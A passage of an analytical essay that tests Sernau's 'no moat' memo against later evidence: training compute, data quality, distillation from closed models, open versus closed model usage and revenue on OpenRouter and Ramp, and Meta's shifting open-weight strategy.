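Sernau's argument holds up better on training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and that training GPT-5, from August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

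The comparison with GPT-4 rests on firmer estimates. Kimi K2.5 used less than a third as much computation as GPT-4 and scored 22 points higher, while Epoch AI estimates the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points. The computation needed for a given level of ability has clearly fallen a lot in three years.

Lambert thinks Chinese labs may be getting more for their money than American ones, but he isn't sure why. Their staff and computing could be cheaper, or their researchers better prepared. A Moonshot engineer told him it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier. Brand added that these companies have far fewer users to serve, which leaves more of their processors free for training.

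Sernau was therefore right that a rival could come close to the best models for much less than the leaders had spent, but wrong that it could do so by improving small models. It still took a training run that only a well-funded company could afford.

### Did data quality beat volume?

Sernau also claimed that data quality "scales better than data size". He noted that many open projects trained on small, carefully chosen datasets, often made by keeping the best answers from an existing model. He took this as a sign that developers might need less data than the accepted rules suggested.

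Biderman and colleagues' results support Sernau more than one might expect. Training on 20 billion tokens of ordinary Python code brought Llama-2-7B to 26.3% on HumanEval, while training on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, about 270 times fewer, brought it to 49.7%. The model went through the smaller set eight times, which still amounts to only about a thirtieth as many training tokens. In Gudibande and colleagues' experiments, 6,000 targeted questions also helped a model where millions of tokens of general conversation had not.

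However, Biderman and colleagues expected this result because the small dataset looks much more like the test. GPT-4 had also generated the questions by making simpler ones harder, so their quality came partly from a giant closed model.

Both examples also concern fine-tuning, after someone else has paid for pretraining. The amount of data still matters a great deal in pretraining, as it did for LLaMA. Thinking Machines Lab says today's leading models learned from tens of trillions of tokens.

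Good data has also become harder to get. Sernau was pleased that the best datasets were free. Lambert said that by 2026, the most advanced data research involved writing problems that current models find hard and building environments that can reliably check the solutions. He and Brand had both heard that Chinese labs were starting to buy these from outside suppliers.

### How much do open models owe to closed ones?

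Imitation was the cheapest source of good data in 2023, and the large open laboratories still seem to use it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms. Anthropic accepts that distillation (another name for imitation) is a legitimate method, but objects to competitors doing it without permission.

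In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) went further and said that overseas laboratories had used distillation extensively to keep pace with American ones. If so, open models are close behind partly because they can learn from closed models, and they would have trouble overtaking those models that way.

Lambert thinks people exaggerate the importance of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. He agrees that Chinese laboratories do this with models such as Claude, but mainly in an early stage of fine-tuning. Most later progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from millions of its own attempts. The technology writer Ben Thompson had argued that distillation was becoming more important because closed models could grade those attempts. Lambert replied that grading them this way would be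 extremely expensive and probably too slow.

He also pointed to the puzzling finding that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. The leading open dataset of worked reasoning used answers from QwQ-32B, a fairly old model, and researchers had tried and failed to improve on that dataset using stronger teachers. Brand argued more simply that if copying were enough, anyone could catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its answers, but nobody had done so.

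Lambert estimates that distillation gains a laboratory a few months in a particular domain. He presents this as a modest effect, but open models trail closed ones by only several months in total. By his estimate, they could be noticeably further behind in some areas without distillation.

Nobody has published a comparison of the same large model trained with and without closed models' answers, and both sides have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, while Lambert builds open models and opposes a crackdown. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urged policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before imposing new restrictions.

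Some evidence may come soon. Anthropic says that in early results its new defences cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If open models depend heavily on such data and can't get it elsewhere, their lag should grow over the next generation or two. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out less than two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so its strong results are little evidence either way.

### What small models are good for

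Small models have improved enormously but haven't overtaken the largest ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and uses only 3 billion for each token. It scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, above GPT-4's 126 and level with Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model six months earlier. Public benchmarks may overstate its ability, but not by enough to explain a 19-point lead over GPT-4. However, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the same month and scored 157, which counts against Sernau's forecast.

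For many jobs that difference doesn't matter. Lambert says that the small Qwen models and Google's Gemma models are hugely popular, and that DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash is used far more than the larger version. He also sees rapid progress among companies that fine-tune open models for specific, valuable tasks, though some of them start from large models such as GLM-5.2.

LoRA is well suited to this kind of work. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up about 35 terabytes, while one copy with 100 add-ons would take up 354 gigabytes. A company could switch between the add-ons as needed. Keeping them separate also avoids the forgetting that Shuttleworth and colleagues found when they merged add-ons one after another.

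Sernau told Google that giant models were slowing it down. But Anthropic notes that frontier labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. A company that stopped training large models would lose one of its best ways of making good small ones.

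## Did users stop paying, was open source the real threat, and did Meta gain?

In the fourth step of his argument, Sernau predicts that customers will leave paid models once free ones are comparable in quality. Open models have now been close behind paid ones for long enough to test this prediction.

Open models may be free to download, but running a large one takes expensive hardware, so many businesses pay a hosting company by the token. Any company with the hardware can host an open model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. Only a closed model's developer and its chosen partners can sell access to it.

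### The customers who paid more

Nagle and Yue (2025) cite the memo in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* as the most famous argument for treating AI as a commodity, which people would choose based on price and performance. They tested this idea using data from OpenRouter, a platform where software developers can use hundreds of open and closed models through one interface.

From May to September 2025, open models processed an average of 21% of OpenRouter's tokens but brought in only 4% of the revenue. Closed models cost about six times as much per token, though open models scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Some customers could apparently have paid less for a better model. Developers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's open Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on science questions (75% to 67%) and programming (52% to 46%) and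 cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1.

Nagle and Yue simulated how much customers would have saved by switching to open models. Whenever an open model beat a closed one on both price and benchmark score in a given week, they moved all of the closed model's usage to the open one. Spending fell by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and how they picked the replacement, with a median of 70.6%. Applying that median to an estimated $35.1 billion market for paid access in 2025 gives $24.8 billion in savings that customers passed up.

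That figure is shaky because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and the data leave out chatbot subscriptions, fine-tuned models and companies that run open models on their own machines. Nagle and Yue argue that OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch, so the wider market probably uses open models even less.

A bigger problem is that the simulation uses benchmark scores as the only measure of a model's value to customers. Open models lag further on private benchmarks than on public ones, so some of the open models rated as better probably weren't better in real work. Customers could also have saved part of the money by switching to a newer, cheaper closed model. But even if the true figure is a small fraction of $24.8 billion, many people in 2025 were paying for restricted models when an open one looked about as good.

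### Why they paid

Christopher Ré, who wrote the Hazy Research post on the memo, had offered a likely explanation. He thought technical moats were eroding but expected the big companies' moats in business and resources to last. He thought power would lie with whoever could deliver what people wanted. For example, he was thrilled that open coding assistants existed but also thought Microsoft's code editor was "amazing".

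Customers' habits fit Ré's view. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenRouter data with records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In any given month, more than half of firms used a single model, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their usage. A new model in Anthropic's Sonnet line drew usage mainly from older Sonnets and hardly affected other companies' models.

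Demirer and colleagues also estimated how usage responds to price by comparing companies that host the same model. A host that cut its price by 10% gained only slightly more than 10% in usage, so its revenue barely changed. That is a weak response for nearly identical products. The estimate covers only the short run, and the team could not fully separate the effect of price from other influences.

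In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle gave some reasons why customers stay with closed models. Companies build their software around a particular closed model, so switching costs money at first even if it saves money later. They may also find it easier to resolve reliability, regulatory and security concerns with a closed supplier. Other customers mistakenly think that using an open model makes their data public.

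The best model is also worth more on hard tasks, but this explains less than one might expect. In late 2025, programmers on OpenRouter used models averaging 0.51 on the index Demirer and colleagues used, while people translating text used models averaging 0.32. The best available model scored above 0.7, but about nine tenths of all tokens went to models at 0.6 or below.

*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes the same pattern in spending data from Ramp, a company that tracks what its business customers buy. Claude Fable 5, then widely seen as the most advanced model on the market, accounted for only 11.4% of what those customers spent on Anthropic's models. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that businesses won't pay a premium for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. Most of the money went to Anthropic's less advanced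 models, so the company evidently sells more than a lead on benchmarks, but open models also have the best chance of taking those sales.

### Open models gained ground in 2026

Open models have started to take such sales on OpenRouter. The table compares shares of spending there a year apart. The 2025 figures come from Nagle and Yue's revenue data for the ten largest developers in the week of 14 September. The 2026 figures come from 智通财经's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026), a Chinese report on research by the brokerage CLSA.

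| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 62% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 27% |
| Google | 19% | 15% at most |
| All open-weight models | 3% | 29% |

(CLSA's summary gives no figure for Google. American companies had 70% of spending, which leaves 15% for Google and every other American developer after Anthropic and OpenAI.)

This is the best evidence for Sernau's fourth step. But total spending on OpenRouter grew more than sixfold over the year, so Anthropic's sales there roughly tripled even though its share fell by more than half.

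Most of the growth in open models came from China. Chinese models, most of them open, rose from 22% of OpenRouter's tokens in January to 65% in September, and their share of spending rose from 6% to 30%. They cost about 80% less than American ones. By mid-July, they accounted for 58% of the tokens American firms used on the platform, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, though, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) warns. It misses what customers buy directly from a developer or through a cloud company. In Ramp's broader data, the share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms serving open models rose only from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Kharazian wrote that this growth had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

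But individual customers have started to move work from closed models to open ones. Thomson Reuters built a model on Alibaba's Qwen for document-review tasks it had run on Claude. The legal technology company Harvey, which had relied on closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, built its Tenet model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Harvey says Tenet beats both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal work. Both companies fine-tuned an open model for a specialized job, the kind of use for which Sernau's argument has always been strongest.

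The effect of open models on prices is harder to judge. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level fell to about a thousandth of what it had been two years earlier. Yet closed developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They tend to release a better one at the same price, and competition among themselves could explain that just as well as competition from open models. Nagle and Yue think cheap open alternatives probably hold closed prices down, but they couldn't show it.

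### The money still went to closed models

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). By comparison, customers spent a total of about $1.5 billion a year through OpenRouter.

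OpenAI's growth may have stalled since then, though the company says it is growing rapidly. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures repeated in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). The data offer little evidence that open models caused a plateau. OpenAI's share of spending on OpenRouter, where switching to an open model is unusually easy, rose 20 percentage points from January to September, more than any other company's. Those figures stop about when the plateau began, so they can't rule out a later shift to open models, but customers could equally have moved to Anthropic.

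A moat should also protect profit, not just revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, and OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, not falling prices. Customers will clearly pay for closed models, but nobody yet knows whether they will pay enough to cover the cost of staying ahead.

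### Which rivals hurt Google?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge in July 2023 that the memo was real but that he disagreed with its conclusions. Later events have mostly supported him on who threatened Google. OpenAI and Anthropic got ahead of Google among business customers, though Sernau had told his colleagues to worry less about OpenAI. In July 2026 Ramp put Anthropic's share of its business market at 43.5% and OpenAI's at 39.7%.

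Open models can bring Google business. Its cloud division rents out computing power, and according to Nolan, Moonshot was in early talks with Google, Microsoft and Amazon about hosting Kimi K3. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue, which would leave most of it with the cloud companies. A company that only sold access to its own models would not earn this hosting revenue.

Google followed some of Sernau's advice by releasing its small Gemma models, but Nagle and Yue describe these as an exception at a company focused almost exclusively on closed models. OpenAI made a similar exception in 2025 with its gpt-oss models.

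Sernau was right that Google needed good small models, but Google could sell them at competitive prices without publishing their weights. Nagle and Yue found that many open models had cheaper closed alternatives, such as Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. Demirer and colleagues found that Google's models processed just over 40% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025.

### Did Meta get its free labour?

Sernau expected Meta to gain from outsiders' free work on LLaMA. If a volunteer made the model run faster, for instance, Meta could use the same technique on the models inside Facebook and Instagram, while a competitor with a different architecture would have to adapt it first.

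Meta had already benefited from something similar with PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI models that came out of Facebook. PyTorch overtook Google's TensorFlow, which had once looked unbeatable to Ré. He credited PyTorch's openness and its developers' willingness to listen to researchers. Google ran its own models on its own software and chips, so it had to be excellent at everything, while engineers at Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and elsewhere shared the work on the PyTorch side.

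Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made much the same argument as Sernau on an earnings call in April 2023, a week before the memo became public. He said that when outside developers used the same tools as Meta, it could easily adopt their innovations. In his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he added that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers standardized on them. He also wrote that Meta doesn't make its living by selling access to models, so giving them away costs it little revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic do rely on selling access, which limits how far Meta's experience can be generalized.

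After the leak, Meta chose to make its models widely available. It released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a licence that let all but the very largest companies use it commercially, and a year later Llama-3.1-405B came close to the best closed models. Meta gained influence as developers treated Llama as the standard base for their own work. It also gained tools such as llama.cpp, which volunteers wrote for Meta's models and which made them cheaper to run.

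Meta gained neither lasting leadership nor much direct revenue. After releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta was accused of training it on test questions, which a Meta executive denied (Fortune, 2026). Meta's models accounted for only a small share of usage on OpenRouter that year. In April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, a closed model, and called the new family "a ground-up overhaul". Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break from Llama, which had received a middling response from users and middling results in independent rankings.

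The overhaul counts against the free-labour theory. Meta had received three years of outside work on its architecture, more than any rival, and still decided to start again. Volunteers had made Llama easier to run and adapt, but they couldn't supply a better base model. Sernau had warned that starting from scratch throws away a community's improvements, but Meta evidently judged those improvements worth less than a fresh start.

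Outside developers have been just as willing to switch models. Nolan cites a finding by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, that a Chinese laboratory had published the largest and most capable open model in almost every month of 2026. Harvey and Thomson Reuters were building on models from Moonshot and Alibaba, much as people had built on LLaMA in 2023. A company gets free labour only while developers prefer to build on its model, and keeping them requires one expensive training run after another.

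The companies that now hold it don't earn much from it either. DeepSeek had revenue of about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026 and a net loss about 1.5 times that, according to a report in The Information that Nolan summarizes. Its revenue averaged about $10 million a month, while Anthropic's was approaching $6 billion. DeepSeek's revenue was growing very fast, but it has to share the market for its own models. In 2025, customers could buy access to DeepSeek-V3 from 16 hosts.

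Meta has since partly returned to open models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported in August that the company had released Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop, along with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that he wanted the United States to lower its barriers to open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones.

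Meta was less forthcoming about its strongest models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it planned to publish the weights. Six weeks later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an open model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta now decides model by model what to give away, much as Sernau had advised Google to do.
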